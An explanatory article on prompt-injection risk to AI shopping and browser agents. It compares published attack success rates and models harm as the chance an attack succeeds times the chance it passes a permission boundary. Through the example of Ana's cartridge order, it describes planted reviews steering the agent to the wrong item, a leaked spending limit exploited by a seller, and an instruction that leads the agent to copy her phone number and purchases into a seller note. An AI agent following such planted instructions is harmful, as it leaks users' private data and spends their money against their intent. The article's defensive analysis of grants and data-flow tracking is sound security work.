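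Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 0.93% of attempts in Anthropic's test but in 30.66% of tasks in Chen and colleagues'. Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Anthropic's attackers succeeded at least once in 9 of the 129 scenarios, or 7.0%. Chen and colleagues' figure includes attacks that only altered the agent's answer. For attacks that had to change something in an application, the rate was 7.90%. The 7.0% and 7.90% rates may be similar by coincidence, because the two tests differ in many other ways. Changes in an application are closer than altered answers to the harm that Ana's grant is meant to prevent. For attacks that had to make such changes, the rate was 28.52% for GPT-5.5 and between 59.45% and 91.41% for the other five models.

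The number of attempts matters just as much. On a separate set of coding, computer-use and tool-use scenarios, Anthropic found that raising the number of attempts from one to 15 increased an attacker's chance of success from 0.2% to 2.0% against Opus 5 and from 3.1% to 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zhang and colleagues' result is weak evidence about commercial products, because 89.3% of the attacks succeeded against their small model when it had no defence. Ana's list of allowed sites would probably have stopped most of these attacks, since the pop-ups led to pages and files on an attacker's server.

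The companies behind these studies have a stake in the results. Anthropic tested its own product, and several researchers on the Chen study work for Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser. Developers are also hard to compare because they publish different information. When VentureBeat compared their documents after the release of Opus 4.8 in May, OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks on its connectors, which link the model to other services. Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini.

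Even one developer's figures may not be comparable over time. Anthropic earlier reported an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, while the rate against Opus 4.8 was 31.5% in the test later used for Opus 5. The attacks had changed, so the higher rate doesn't mean Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable.

### An attack rate and a guarantee

Let *r* be the probability that the model requests a forbidden action, and *b* the probability that such a request gets past the boundary. The probability that the forbidden effect occurs is *r* × *b*. The studies of models without safeguards estimate *r* for a particular set of attacks. A permission grant should make *b* zero for every forbidden action, so that *r* × *b* is zero whatever the value of *r*.

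Auto mode also lowers *b*, but it relies on a classifier to identify actions that look dangerous, and a new attack may get past it. Ana's enforcement point compares $53 with $50, so clever wording can't change the result. Her guarantee still depends on the software being correct and covering every route to an order. The tests can reveal errors in that software, but passing them doesn't prove that none remain.

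Someone who confuses the two questions may dismiss a real flaw. OpenAI declined Roesner and Kohlbrenner's report because it lacked a complete attack. A complete attack would have shown that *r* was above zero for one model on one day. They had reported a flaw in the browser, which would let the stolen data through whenever the model was deceived.

When the grant allows an action, *b* is 1. The enforcement point releases the request whether Ana's own words or a planted review led to it, so her protection depends entirely on how well the model resists planted instructions.

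### Harm inside a valid grant

A planted review persuades the agent that `ink-black-21` replaces Ana's usual `ink-black-12`. Both cost $42, but the new cartridge doesn't fit her printer. The account, site, $48 total and number of orders all match the grant, so the order goes through. Ana loses at most $48 and may be able to return the cartridge. Naming the item in the grant would have blocked the order.

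Suppose shop.example hosts outside sellers, and a dishonest one lists `ink-black-12` but sends an empty cartridge. Naming the item doesn't help, because the order is for that item. Ana could also name the seller, which would keep out unknown sellers but not a familiar one who starts to cheat. No check on the request can establish what will be in the parcel, so she has to rely on the shop's refund policy or dispute the payment.

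A seller could also exploit the limit. The prompt includes the $50 limit so that the agent can plan, and a planted question might lead the agent to reveal it. A seller who can change prices quickly could then raise the price of the $42 cartridge to $44, which brings the order to exactly $50.

**Private text in an order note.** The checkout page has a box for a note to the seller. A planted review contains an instruction to copy Ana's phone number and last five purchases into the note "for warranty registration". The agent orders the right cartridge for $48, and the seller receives her private information with the order. The $50 limit doesn't cap this loss, and Ana can't get the information back.

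The enforcement point can prevent this by refusing any order that includes a note, unless Ana has approved the note's exact text. It needs the same rule for gift messages, delivery instructions and any other free text in the request. The agent could still leak a little information through its choice of product. If an attacker lists eight almost identical cartridges, the agent can reveal which of eight age groups Ana belongs to by which one it buys.

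### Tracking data from source to destination

The order note is harmful because of where its text came from, but the enforcement point checks only the request. Data-flow tracking records the source of each piece of information and checks that source before the information leaves. CaMeL, a research system from 2025, applies this idea to AI agents. According to Meng and colleagues, CaMeL and a similar system, Fides, separate trusted from untrusted text and use the trusted text to control what the agent does and where data goes. Both build on the programmer Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two models.

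A design of this kind would handle Ana's order in four steps:

1. A planning model reads only her request and writes a short program that finds the cartridge, checks the price and places the order.
2. A second model reads the shop's pages and fills in values such as the price. It can't use tools or change the program.
3. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and the parties who may receive it.
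4. Before each action, the software compares those labels with the rules for that action.

When the program combines values, the result keeps the restrictions of all of them. If *R*(*v*) is the set of parties who may receive value *v*, then a note made from *v*₁ and *v*₂ may go only to *R*(*v*₁) ∩ *R*(*v*₂). Suppose Ana's phone number may go to the shop but not to outside sellers. Any note that contains the number has the same restriction, even if the model has reworded the rest. If the note is addressed to an outside seller, the software blocks it or asks Ana.

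Tracking would not detect the empty cartridge, because no data went to the wrong place. It could help with the wrong ink. The name `ink-black-21` may come from the shop's own catalogue, which the software trusts, even though a stranger's review determined the choice. To catch that influence, the system would have to label choices as well as copied text, but it would then have to ask Ana about nearly every purchase for which the agent had read reviews.

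The method also needs actions with a clear meaning. Meng and colleagues point out that CaMeL and Fides assume tools such as "send email", whereas a browser agent clicks and types. To adapt CaMeL to agents that operate a screen, Foerster and colleagues had the program check what is displayed before each action. Meng and colleagues say a misleading page could still steer that version into the wrong branch of its program.

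The later systems, COBRA and SPIDES, reduce these problems, but COBRA completes fewer tasks and SPIDES requires more approvals. Both also need someone to describe or label each website. For a reorder, Ana can get much of the same protection with less effort by naming the cartridge and requiring an empty note. Tracking is more useful when she can't specify the result in advance, as when the agent has to read her mail and write a reply.
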